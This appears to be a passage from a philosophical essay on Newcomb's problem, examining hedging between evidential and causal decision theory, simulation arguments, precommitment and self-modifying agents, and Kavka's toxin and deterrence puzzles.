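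The case therefore depends on the inductive argument, which needs to establish very little when the number of agents is large. Suppose there are a billion agents, each correlated with the choice, positively or negatively, at a strength of 0.01. An agent with 1% credence in EDT then needs to expect only 1,025 more positively correlated agents than negatively correlated ones, about one in a million of the total. An agent would have to be strangely close to neutral between the two directions not to expect that much. It is also uncomfortable to stake lives on a difference that nobody could measure.

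### When one theory outweighs everything

With a billion correlated agents, one chance in 88 million that EDT is right would be enough to settle the choice. Baker (2024) calls this kind of result fanatical in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, though the paper is about moral theories. In his example, someone with one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. Telling the truth is worth 10 and lying −100 on the Kantian view, compared with 1 and 2 on the utilitarian view. Weighted by credence, the truth is worth 4 and the lie −32. The truth would still have the higher value if the credence in Kantian ethics were only 1%. The theory with the largest stakes can determine the decision even at low credence, just as a mugger might get someone's wallet by promising an astronomical reward that the victim cannot rule out.

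A decision theory can't inflate the stakes as much as a moral theory can. EDT and CDT assign the same values to outcomes and average them using probabilities that add up to 1, so the stakes under either theory can't exceed the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes the agent thinks possible. In a universe with 10¹⁶ future people, however, that difference can be so large that the limit hardly restricts the stakes.

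One might instead cap how much value any outcome can have. Baker argues that a cap does not help someone who has any credence in an uncapped moral theory, such as the view that each additional happy life is as valuable as the last. One could also rescale the theories statistically so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger. Baker objects that hedging would then no longer respond to the stakes. Applying this rescaling to the wager could remove the difference on which the argument depends.

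A less ambitious wager avoids most of this trouble. MacAskill and colleagues state their hedging premise for theories whose credences "aren't very different". An agent with 5% or 10% credence in EDT needs at most a hundred or so weakly correlated agents to justify taking one box in Moral Newcomb, and it is prudent to act on a 5% chance when the stakes are some twenty times larger. People insure their houses against much less likely events. The lowest rows of the table require acting on tiny probabilities, which many people would refuse to do in any other context.

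### An infinite universe

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many exact copies of the agent facing the same boxes. If each copy saves ten lives, the total is the same infinity as if each saves one. Simple addition would therefore leave EDT indifferent between the options, even though infinitely many copies might seem to make the wager irresistible.

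MacAskill and colleagues avoid this with a principle that Arntzenius adapted from work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. One draws a region of space and time around the agent and expands it without limit. One act is better than another if, beyond some size, its expected value within the region is always higher. As the region grows, it includes more correlated agents, so the stakes under EDT increase without limit, while those under CDT stay at one life. For any credence in EDT above zero, one-boxing therefore always has the higher expected value beyond some size. The exact exchange rate between the theories' values no longer matters either, so long as it is finite. One-boxing also comes out better under Bostrom's proposal to represent infinite values with hyperreal numbers, which can be infinite and still differ in size.

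The growing-region principle has a serious problem because it conflicts with the Pareto principle, on which worlds containing the same people with the same welfare are equally good. If people were moved around so that everyone whom anti-correlated agents save was closer to the agent than anyone whom correlated agents save, the growing-region principle would switch to favouring two-boxing, even though the same people would exist and fare equally well. Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who keeps Pareto, together with other plausible assumptions, must accept that for many pairs of infinite worlds, neither is better and the two are not equally good.

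MacAskill and colleagues conclude that people who want to avoid such widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager. For someone who accepts the incomparability, EDT may be unable to rank the two options. CDT still ranks taking both boxes higher, because doing so causes one more person to be saved and affects no one else.

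## When causal reasoning itself favours one box

An agent can be certain that CDT is the right theory and still be unsure what its choice would cause. Under CDT, the agent holds fixed whatever it cannot influence. Whether it can influence the contents of box B is a question of fact, and an agent with some doubt about the answer may have a purely causal reason to take one box.

### If the choice might determine the contents

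Lewis's version of CDT already has room for this doubt. To the two usual dependency hypotheses (box B is full whatever the agent does, or empty whatever it does), a less certain agent adds a third, on which box B is full if the agent takes only that box and empty if it takes both. Let e now be the credence in this third hypothesis (in the last section it was the credence in EDT), and let q be the credence that box B is full if the choice has no influence. Then:

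- One-boxing: eM + (1 − e)qM
- Two-boxing: eT + (1 − e)(qM + T) = T + (1 − e)qM

The term (1 − e)qM appears on both lines, so one-boxing is better when eM > T, or

e > T/M

With the standard prizes, the threshold is 0.1%. If the influence is imperfect, so that the contents match the choice only with probability p, the condition becomes e > T/((2p − 1)M). The same formula applies to an agent that hedges between CDT and EDT, although the agent here has no doubts about CDT.

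In the asteroid case q does not drop out, because the weak deflector adds nothing if the agent also has the strong one. One-boxing is better by 0.9 if the choice determines the contents and worse by 0.1(1 − q) if it doesn't, so causal reasoning favours one-boxing when 0.9e > 0.1(1 − q)(1 − e).

| Box A | Box B, if full | Credence in influence above which a causal agent takes one box |
|---|---|---|
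| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Deflector, 10% | Deflector, 100% | 9.9% if q = 0.01; 0.1% if q = 0.99 |
| Gum | 1,000,000 lives | One in a trillion, if the gum is worth a millionth of a life |
| 1,000,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives and gum | Almost 100% |

A causal agent with a credence of 1% would therefore take one box when a million dollars is at stake, but when the Earth is at stake, it would take both boxes if it expected to do so.

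### Where the doubt could come from

Trickery is the least exotic way the agent's choice could affect what is in box B, since it requires only ordinary causation. A stage magician could empty the box through the table as the agent reaches for box A. Few people who met a stranger with two boxes would put the chance of such a trick below 0.1%.

Backward causation is harder to take seriously, but Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, use an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett to show what evidence for it might look like. In the example, Dummett finds over several months that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes the case a Newcomb-style problem because the envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, and silence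 saves tuppence either way. In 1954 Dummett called the link "quasi-causal". By 1964 he was writing of bringing about the past, and on that description CDT itself recommends paying the tuppence.

A Predictor's good record is not evidence that the agent's choice determines what is in box B if a brain scan explains the record equally well. The randomized trial that MacDermott and colleagues describe would separate the two explanations. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, a Predictor that relies on a scan should be right only half the time. Suppose the contents of box B match the coin twenty times in a row. Without any influence, the chance of that is about one in a million, so an agent that began with e at one in a million should now think it about as likely as not that its choice determines the contents, by trickery or otherwise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagines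 a less controlled version, in which a player practises with Monopoly money, feints towards one box, tries self-deception and takes hallucinogens, and the Predictor is right every time. Carlsmith thinks it would soon feel as though one could decide what the box contains. He uses the case to argue against CDT, but a causal agent with that experience would have good reason to raise e.

One can object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. Nozick set aside influence backwards in time, and Neal gives the players such strong evidence about the setup that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken. Under those assumptions, e is zero. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, likewise treat causal independence as essential, because without it the problem no longer separates causal from evidential agents by their choices. They discuss the philosopher Nikk Effingham's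 view that a causal agent should take one box, for causal reasons, when time travel is involved. They disagree, and think a causal agent can still coherently take both boxes in that case.

Price and Liu deny that causal theorists can settle the matter by stipulating a definition of causation, because what counts as causation is part of the dispute. If causes must by definition come before their effects, Price and Liu ask why an agent should care about causation in that sense, given that people who say "Click!" receive no bills. If instead A causes B just when it makes sense to do A to get B, nobody can say whether one-boxing causes the million until they know whether one-boxing makes sense. Price and Liu call this "an equation with too many variables". The agent could not then use the threshold T/M to decide, because it would have to know what to choose before it could assign e.

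The coin-toss trial gives causal theorists a partial answer. It tests for influence without assuming anything about the order of events or which choice is rational. An ordinary Predictor with a brain scanner would fail it. Price and Liu would presumably ask why an agent that is not tossing a coin should care about the result. But their argument doesn't show that a causal agent must give e a substantial value when it knows a scan explains the record.

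### Small chances and Pascal's mugging

A rule that lets a credence of one in a trillion decide a choice looks suspicious. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later wrote as a dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice its value tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. The offer then outweighs any doubt Pascal will admit to, and he hands over the wallet. Pascal's calculation has the same form as the causal agent's. He hands over the wallet when his credence in the promise exceeds the wallet's value divided by the reward's, which is T/M.

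The resemblance is slight for the standard prizes and the asteroid. The standard prizes require a chance of only 0.1%, but anyone who fastens a seat belt for a short drive acts on a much smaller chance than that. The asteroid can require almost 10%. As with hedging, these thresholds stay the same if both prizes grow in proportion.

The case with gum in box A is different. If box B might hold a billion lives instead of a million, the threshold falls from one in a trillion to one in a quadrillion, even though the agent has learned nothing new about its influence. Anyone who made the prize in box B sound larger could therefore lower the threshold without offering evidence, as the mugger does. Here the agent loses only a stick of gum, but if it followed the rule consistently, it would give up much more for a large enough promise.

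The Predictor's record does provide something that Pascal lacks. The mugger might, for all Pascal knows, reward people who refuse him, and that possibility could cancel the promise. Let e′ be the credence that the choice determines the contents the wrong way round, so that taking both boxes fills box B. The condition for one-boxing becomes

e − e′ > T/M

In Newcomb's problem, the record of full boxes for one-boxers is strong evidence against the reversed hypothesis, so e′ should be far smaller than e. The agent therefore has a reason to expect any influence to favour taking one box, even if it thinks any influence is very unlikely.

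The economist Robin Hanson suggested blocking the mugging by lowering one's credence in any hypothesis in proportion to the number of people whose fate one would control if it were true. With a million lives at stake, this would reduce a credence of 1% to one in a hundred million, still ten thousand times the threshold in the gum case. Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty would force people to reject a theory on which they had great influence, even if the evidence for it were overwhelming.

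A causal theorist can consistently ignore extremely small chances. That policy would lead to two-boxing when the only reason to one-box is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the choice affects what the boxes contain. It would make no difference to an agent that suspects a magician's trick and puts the chance at 2%.

### The agent may be the simulation

Suppose the Predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent's deliberation. The simulated agent seems to face two boxes. If it takes one, the Predictor fills the real box B, and if it takes both, the Predictor leaves B empty. The simulated choice comes first and causes the contents of the real box, so nothing influences the past. This point comes up in the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post defending the argument. An early source for the idea is the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog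 post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*.

Neal assumes that consciousness depends on how something functions, whatever it is made of. A good enough simulation would then have experiences like the agent's, and an agent that knew how the Predictor worked could not tell whether it was the real player. Carlsmith explains why the Predictor has to keep the simulation from learning that it is simulated. If the simulation saw a sign on the wall saying so, it could take one box and cause the Predictor to supply the million. The real player, seeing no sign, could then take both boxes and make the prediction wrong.

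The table gives the amount that the real player receives, depending on what the agent does and what its situation is.

| | Agent is real, box B full | Agent is real, box B empty | Agent is simulated, real player takes one box | Agent is simulated, real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

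Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by T in the first two columns and worse by M in the other two. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it cares about the real player's winnings in either case. One-boxing is better when sM > (1 − s)T, or

s > T/(M + T)

For the standard prizes this is just under 0.1%. With one real player and one simulation, s would naturally be 1/2, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

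In the asteroid case, if an agent is 99% confident its other version will take both deflectors, causal reasoning favours one box only when s is above 9.9%. At s = 1/2, taking one box raises the agent's estimate of the Earth's chance of survival by about 40 percentage points. So the argument does not require the agent to start by expecting to one-box.

### How far the argument extends

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a less accurate Predictor. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills box B at random on heads, so its forecasts are 75% accurate. The probability s that the agent should assign to being simulated depends on a dispute about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a subject once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember any earlier waking.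 "Halfers" treat the two results of the toss as equally likely, which gives s = 1/4. "Thirders" give more weight to the result that produces more wakings, or here more copies of the agent, which gives s = 1/3. Both values are far above 0.1%.

Another advantage of thirding is that a causal agent takes one box above exactly the same accuracy as an evidential agent. To achieve an accuracy of p, the Predictor simulates the agent with probability 2p − 1, so a thirder's odds of being simulated are (2p − 1) to 1. The condition sM > (1 − s)T then becomes (2p − 1)M > T, which gives a threshold of 0.5005 for the standard prizes.

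Cooper and colleagues ask whether such agreement is possible in Newcomb-style problems generally. They compare CDT's recommendations with the ex ante optimal policy, the one that an agent would do best to have adopted before finding itself in the problem, treating its policy as evidence about everything that depends on it. A policy can include randomizing, such as one-boxing with probability 0.9. Predictors and correlated agents respond to the policy in some way, and the results depend on how smooth their responses are:

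- If a response could have come from running a fixed number of simulations and acting on what they did, the best policy is among those that CDT permits a thirder.
- If the response is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some of the policies that CDT permits in those models approach the best ones.
- If the response is differentiable, so that it has a definite rate of change everywhere, CDT permits the best policy without any model of simulations. The agent gives itself some credence of being each predictor or correlated agent, weighted roughly by how strongly that one responds to its policy.
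- If the response can jump, there is a problem in which no reasonable division of credence makes CDT permit the best policy. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise.

Nozick's own Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone who randomizes at all, so its response is discontinuous and the positive results don't strictly apply to it.

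CDT may also permit worse policies, since these results show only that it permits the best one. Neal considers a Predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The agent has credence 3/4 that it is a simulation, but a simulated choice affects the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. If the agent is sure that all its other versions will take both boxes, its own choice cannot change the majority, and taking both is better by an average of $250. Two-boxing is then a stable policy for a causal agent. CDT also permits the best policy, which is to one-box except about once in 6,000 times and is worth eight cents more than always one-boxing. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, CDT permits both the best policy, cooperating with probability 0.88, and the worst, cooperating with probability 0.36.

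### Predictors that simulate no one

A Predictor might instead read the agent's DNA at birth or judge its character. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet, where a Predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it uses church membership lists or bowling scores. Such a Predictor runs no simulation that the agent could turn out to be, so the agent has no reason to think that its choice determines what is in the box, and Neal says it should take both boxes.

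Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction anyway, because anything sure to act exactly as the agent does counts as a copy of it when choosing. Their mathematics shows which credences would make this work, but the credences still need support. A detailed simulation gives the agent a reason to wonder whether it is in the simulation, but with a bowling score, its only reason to wonder is that doing so would lead to a better policy.

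The possibility that the agent is a simulation matters less the more accurate a Predictor could be without simulating anyone. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy requires simulation, because a choice can depend on which memory happens to surface or whether a pencil breaks. If he is right, the extreme accuracy that makes one-boxing attractive also gives a causal agent reason to one-box, so the attraction is no longer evidence for EDT. Carlsmith doubts that the Predictor needs a simulation that the agent might actually be. A Predictor could read the work of someone who has defended two-boxing in print for twenty years and easily predict their choice, although Neal would reply that it must also predict undecided people.

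Neal points out that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's brain state, but the Predictor may not need one. Aaronson replied to a commenter that calculating the probabilities would be enough to produce the paradox. Neal thinks a program on an ordinary computer would be easy to copy, though he leaves open whether the right choice for a program is the same as for a person.

### Agents that care only about themselves

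The threshold for s depends on the assumption that a simulated agent wants the real player to be rich. Carlsmith describes a simulated agent that doesn't care what is in the boxes, because the Predictor will shut it down as soon as it has chosen. An agent with these preferences should consider only the case in which it is real. In that case two-boxing gains it $1,000, which is an expected gain of $500 if it has an even chance of being simulated.

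Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are almost the same as the real player's, and ordinary self-interest already involves caring about a future person who differs somewhat from oneself. Carlsmith answers that this criticizes the agent's preferences without defending CDT, which is supposed to advise selfish agents too. He is right, but the agent needs to care only a little. If it values the real player's winnings at a fraction w of its own, one-boxing is better when swM > (1 − s)T. At s = 1/2, this holds for any w above 0.1%.

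The objection is weaker still when the Earth's survival depends on what is in box B. An altruist has the same reason to want eight billion people to live whether she is on the Earth or in the Predictor's computer. The simulation argument is therefore more convincing for a catastrophe than for a cash prize, provided that the agent cares about the people outside the simulation.

It still doesn't cover every case in which people find CDT's advice implausible. Carlsmith's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two perfect copies of a deterministic program, which receive identical inputs and each want money only for themselves. He thinks defecting against the copy is "totally crazy". He would also cooperate if the copies wore hats of different colours, so that each knew which one it was, as long as their choices were still strongly enough correlated. A selfish causal agent in either version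 has no uncertainty that would give it a reason to cooperate.

### What it takes for CDT to recommend two boxes

CDT is guaranteed to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the agent is certain, or very nearly certain, that it cannot influence the contents and that it is the real player. The usual description of the problem includes this certainty, but someone who met an actual Predictor would need evidence for it. With a million dollars at stake, a doubt of little more than 0.1% on either point can lead a causal agent to take one box. In the asteroid case, an agent that expects to two-box can have a doubt of nearly 10% and still take both.

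A causal agent that takes one box on these grounds still disagrees with EDT. If it learned that the Predictor had worked from a blood sample taken years ago, and that there was no trick, it would take both boxes, whereas an evidential agent that still trusted the Predictor's accuracy would continue to take one.

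## Changing the decision rule before the prediction

An agent that is certain it can't influence the contents of box B when it chooses may still be able to influence them beforehand. The Predictor acts on what its scan finds, so an agent that turns itself into a one-boxer before the scan causes the Predictor to fill the box. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that even causal theorists accept this. The agent could make the change by precommitment, which irrevocably fixes its later choice, or by self-modification, which replaces its decision rule.

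### What the change is worth

Suppose the Predictor will scan a settled two-boxer tomorrow, and p = 0.99. With the standard prizes, the agent can expect $990,000 if it becomes a one-boxer and $11,000 if it remains a two-boxer. A causal agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer. In the asteroid case, becoming a one-boxer raises the Earth's chance of survival from 0.109 to 0.99.

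These gaps equal the differences in expected value between one-boxing and two-boxing under EDT. The agent's predisposition causes both its decision and the prediction. An evidential agent treats its decision as evidence of its predisposition, and therefore of the prediction. An agent that rewrites itself before the scan sets the predisposition, which then causes the decision and the prediction. Either way, the probability that box B is full is 0.99 for a one-boxer and 0.01 for a two-boxer, so the expected values are the same. The change is also worthwhile above the same predictor accuracy at which an evidential agent starts to take one box.

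This assumes that the Predictor recognizes recent converts as reliably as it does lifelong one-boxers. If it recognized only 60% of converts, the change would be worth $600,000 − $11,000 = $589,000.

The gain comes entirely from the new predisposition, which raises the expected contents of box B by $980,000. The act of one-boxing costs the agent the $1,000 in box A. A causal agent would like to avoid that cost by convincing the Predictor that it will one-box and then taking both boxes. But a 99% accurate Predictor would usually foresee this, so the agent needs a change that will last until it has chosen.

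When the prize is money, the agent can commit to one-boxing without changing its decision rule. Before the scan, it could sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking box A. Two-boxing would then leave it $1,000 worse off whatever box B contained, so ordinary CDT would recommend one-boxing. A fine would not deter an agent that cares only about whether the Earth survives. Such an agent would have to make box A inaccessible to itself, perhaps by having someone lock the weak deflector away, or change how it decides.

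The size of the catastrophe matters because the agent must weigh the benefit of changing its decision rule against the drawbacks. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of ever meeting the Predictor, becoming a one-boxer is worth 98 cents with the standard prizes and about 7,000 expected lives with the Earth at stake.

An agent might also not know whether the scan has already happened. Committing to one box gains what is at stake according to EDT if the scan is still to come, but loses what is at stake according to CDT if it is over. With the standard prizes, the agent should therefore commit if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the scan is still to come. In the asteroid case, the threshold is about 10% if the agent would otherwise expect to two-box. These thresholds are the same as the credences in EDT above which a hedging agent takes one box.

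### An agent that is about to be copied

CDT can recommend a modification at one time and reject it later, although the agent wants the same thing throughout. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show this with an agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player cares only about its own payoff. Both receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. The case has four steps:

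1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and its copy may each modify themselves.
4. They play.

At the first step there is only one agent, and any change it makes to itself will carry over to the copy. If it keeps CDT, both players will defect and it will receive 1. If it modifies itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will receive 2. CDT therefore recommends the modification.

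Suppose the agent did not modify itself and has reached the third step. Let c be its credence that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2c, while defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for any c, so CDT recommends against becoming a cooperator. The other player reasons the same way, and each receives 1. The calculation holds c fixed, although the two players are identical and neither can modify itself unless the other does too.

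Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent's preferences do not fully determine what it is trying to achieve. That also depends on how the agent works out what would happen if it acted differently, and under CDT the result depends on when it does this. They call the preferences and this method together an optimization target, and say that CDT's target drifts. A causal agent at the first step has reason to stop the drift, but its modification must also prevent the players from changing themselves back at the third step, or they would both defect after all.

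CDT does not favour cooperation for its own sake, even at the first step. If the players will be able to tell which of them is the original, an agent that cares only about the original's payoff would do best to install a rule under which the copy cooperates and the original defects. The original would then receive a payoff of 3.

### Whether the advice counts against CDT

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it expected to face Newcomb's problem, since access to its own source code makes precommitment easy. If it did not know the problem's form in advance, it would have to become an agent that does well in Newcomb-style problems generally. This was one of his reasons for seeking a theory that gives an agent the right disposition from the start. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" and think it cannot be a full account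 of the best available action. They say EDT has a similar instability.

Causal theorists can accept the advice but deny that it counts against their theory. Joyce's Rachel, who wishes she were the refusing type, could have acted on that wish before the psychologist made his forecast. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into two stages. Until the Predictor has gathered its information, the agent can still affect what goes into box B and should commit to one-boxing. After that, Burgess thinks, the evidence unequivocally supports taking both boxes.

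CDT can recommend becoming a one-boxer today and still imply, without contradiction, that one-boxing tomorrow will waste $1,000. It evaluates each act by its own effects, and installing a rule has different effects from taking a box.

A large enough bribe could also make it rational to become almost any kind of agent. Suppose a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who takes a pill that makes them believe 17 is even. Many people would do well to take the pill, but 17 would still be odd. Similarly, becoming a one-boxer can be a good decision even if one-boxing is a mistake. Schwarz discusses a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives a million dollars to agents disposed to two-box. An agent that expected to meet this demon would have reason to become a two-boxer, but one-boxers would not take that as a refutation of their view.

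Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that one can always design a problem that rewards a bad rule. But they think this explains a rule's success only if there are independent grounds for thinking the rule bad. Saying this about one-boxing in general begs the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational. They also repeat Yudkowsky's earlier point that the Predictor, unlike the briber, responds to a forecast of what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides to do it.

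Yudkowsky and Soares's more specific argument compares Newcomb's problem with a case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, smoking is worth 1,000, and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. They imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments, one before the prediction to take a single box, and one before the cancer spreads to give up smoking. The agent accepts the first because it makes the million much more likely. It rejects the second because it would lose 1,000 and do nothing to prevent cancer. They infer that the problems differ in a way that matters to the decision, so a rational agent could both one-box and smoke, contrary to what Gibbard and Harper had argued.

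The two offers do show that a predisposition to one-box causes the prediction, whereas a predisposition to smoke does not cause the lesion. But a causal theorist can say that this matters only while the agent can still change its predisposition. By the time the agent faces the boxes, their contents are as fixed as the lesion.

### Theories that recommend themselves

Brian Skyrms made the question more precise in 1982. Choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a rule to that choice and see whether it recommends itself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) defines this using comprehensive strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem. A rule is self-recommending for an agent with given credences and utilities if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks best.

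Meacham does not expect a good rule to pass this test from every perspective. For example, a woman who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar, but would start drinking if she went, should stay at home. The strategy of going and not drinking ranks higher than staying at home, because the ranking assumes she would stick to it. Agents that expect to forget what they know, or to start wanting different things, raise similar problems. Meacham therefore considers only agents that learn normally, keep the same utilities and are confident they will follow their rule.

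Even with these restrictions, neither EDT nor CDT always recommends itself. EDT doesn't recommend itself when both boxes are transparent. An agent who follows EDT will take both boxes whatever they contain. The Predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets $1,000. An agent with a rule of taking only box B, whatever it contains, would usually get $1 million, so before the prediction EDT recommends adopting that rule instead.

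CDT fails even in a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she will lose 10 units of utility if she accepts infinitely many. No single piece makes the difference between accepting finitely many and infinitely many, so she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 units. By CDT's own standards, following a rule to stop after the hundredth piece would be much better.

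Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who introduced the apple case, blame Eve's inability to bind herself to stop, not her decision theory. If she could bind herself, she would do so under CDT, and an evidential agent would likewise bind itself to one-box before seeing into the transparent boxes. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying the agents would be fine in some other situation. That would be a good excuse if every rule led to disaster without binding, but some rules do not.

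Meacham offers one such rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the start. The agent evaluates whole strategies by its initial credences and utilities, then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. The rule avoids losses the agent could have foreseen, but it can require an act the agent knows to be worse. Suppose both boxes in the asteroid case are transparent, the Predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent sees that box B is empty. The evidential version of Meacham's theory requires it to leave the weak deflector behind, because always taking only box B looked best beforehand. The Earth then has no chance of survival instead of a 10% chance. Meacham acknowledges that one-boxing when the contents are visible is counterintuitive.

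In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) argues that a decision theory that advises against its own use cannot be correct. If such a theory were correct, its verdicts about what is permissible would all be true, including the verdict that using it is impermissible. But Pettigrew thinks it could never be impermissible for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all true. Permitting its own use is not enough to make a theory correct, since a theory that permitted everything would also permit its own use.

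This argument works well for the rivals of expected utility theory that Pettigrew examines, because he measures the value of using a theory only by the options it selects. In Newcomb's problem, having a theory also affects which options the agent will get. A briber who pays people to abandon the correct theory could make it impermissible to keep using that theory, even though its verdicts remained true. So the fact that an agent should, by CDT's own standard, replace CDT before the scan is not enough to refute it. It is, however, a good reason not to build an agent that follows CDT if one expects the agent to meet a Predictor.

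### Intentions that pay and acts that do not

Philosophers discussed choices with this structure before anyone applied them to self-modifying machines. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects this intention, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

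A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars, but by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. The contract forbids hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because they depend on our reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most later writers agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to.

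Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that Newcomb's problem and Kavka's toxin puzzle both show that one can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. This makes Burgess's earlier advice harder to follow, because someone who believes that two-boxing will be rational after the scan cannot sincerely commit to one-boxing beforehand merely by resolving to do it. They also need some way to bind themselves to that choice. Kavka's contract forbids this, but a program that can edit its own decision rule can do it.

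*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) had already described the same problem in nuclear deterrence. A nation believes that only a threat of retaliation can prevent a nuclear attack, and that its enemy would probably find out if it were bluffing. It must therefore really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy humanity, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out its threat.

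Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people, retaliation would kill another 100 million, and a sincere threat to retaliate would reduce the chance of attack from 10% to 1%. Expected deaths are 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million without the threat and 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million with it. Forming the intention to retaliate reduces expected deaths by eight million, but carrying it out would kill 100 million people and save none. The example also shows why Kavka requires that retaliation do no more than roughly as much harm as the attack. If retaliation would kill more than 900 million people, even a threat this effective would increase expected deaths.

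Kavka argues that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention has "autonomous effects" that do not depend on the act. The $980,000 that a one-boxing predisposition adds to the expected contents of box B is such an effect. But he also argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form a deterrent intention to retaliate, because it would recognize its conclusive reasons not to. Such an agent is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue" and would have to make itself less rational or less good to form the intention.

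An agent whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, whereas a converted one-boxer must leave box A behind even when everything goes well. But the one-boxer's sacrifice is small, while retaliation after a failed threat is a second catastrophe. In the asteroid case, if an agent is 99% confident that box B is full, leaving the weak deflector behind reduces the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point.

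### Gauthier on carrying out a rational plan

According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if forming an intention maximizes an agent's expected utility, it is rational both to form the intention and to carry it out, even if the act itself does not maximize expected utility. On this view, an agent that rationally committed itself to one-boxing would also be rational to leave box A behind. It could form the intention without hypnosis or reprogramming, because it would expect to have good reason to carry it out.

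In 1984 Gauthier applied the argument to deterrence, which implied that retaliating after a failed threat could be rational. He departed from parts of that work in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994). According to MacIntosh (2013), the later theory endorses fulfilling assurances but not threats.

One can separate the two by asking whether carrying out the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the plan. Someone who gets help today by promising to help tomorrow can keep the promise and still come out ahead. But a nation that retaliates after its threat has failed only adds to the deaths. By this test, a committed one-boxer should carry out its plan, because it can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if it had never committed itself. Kavka's millionaire should also drink the toxin.

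Lewis denied that if it is rational to form an intention, it must also be rational to act on it. In *Devil's Bargains*, he evaluates the two separately, so forming the intention to retaliate might be right even though retaliating would be wrong. Even someone who thinks that an intention and its act must be rational together could argue in the other direction, that because retaliating or drinking the toxin is pointless, the intention was never rational.

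Lewis's view, which assesses the intention and the act separately, seems to me more plausible. By the time the agent acts, the intention has either brought its benefits or failed to, and Gauthier does not explain why those benefits should still count in favour of the act. The problem is clearest when a nuclear threat has failed. Gauthier withdrew his endorsement of threats, which makes his theory easier to accept but does not answer the question. A drawback of Lewis's view is that a rational agent may be unable to form a useful intention unless it binds or modifies itself.

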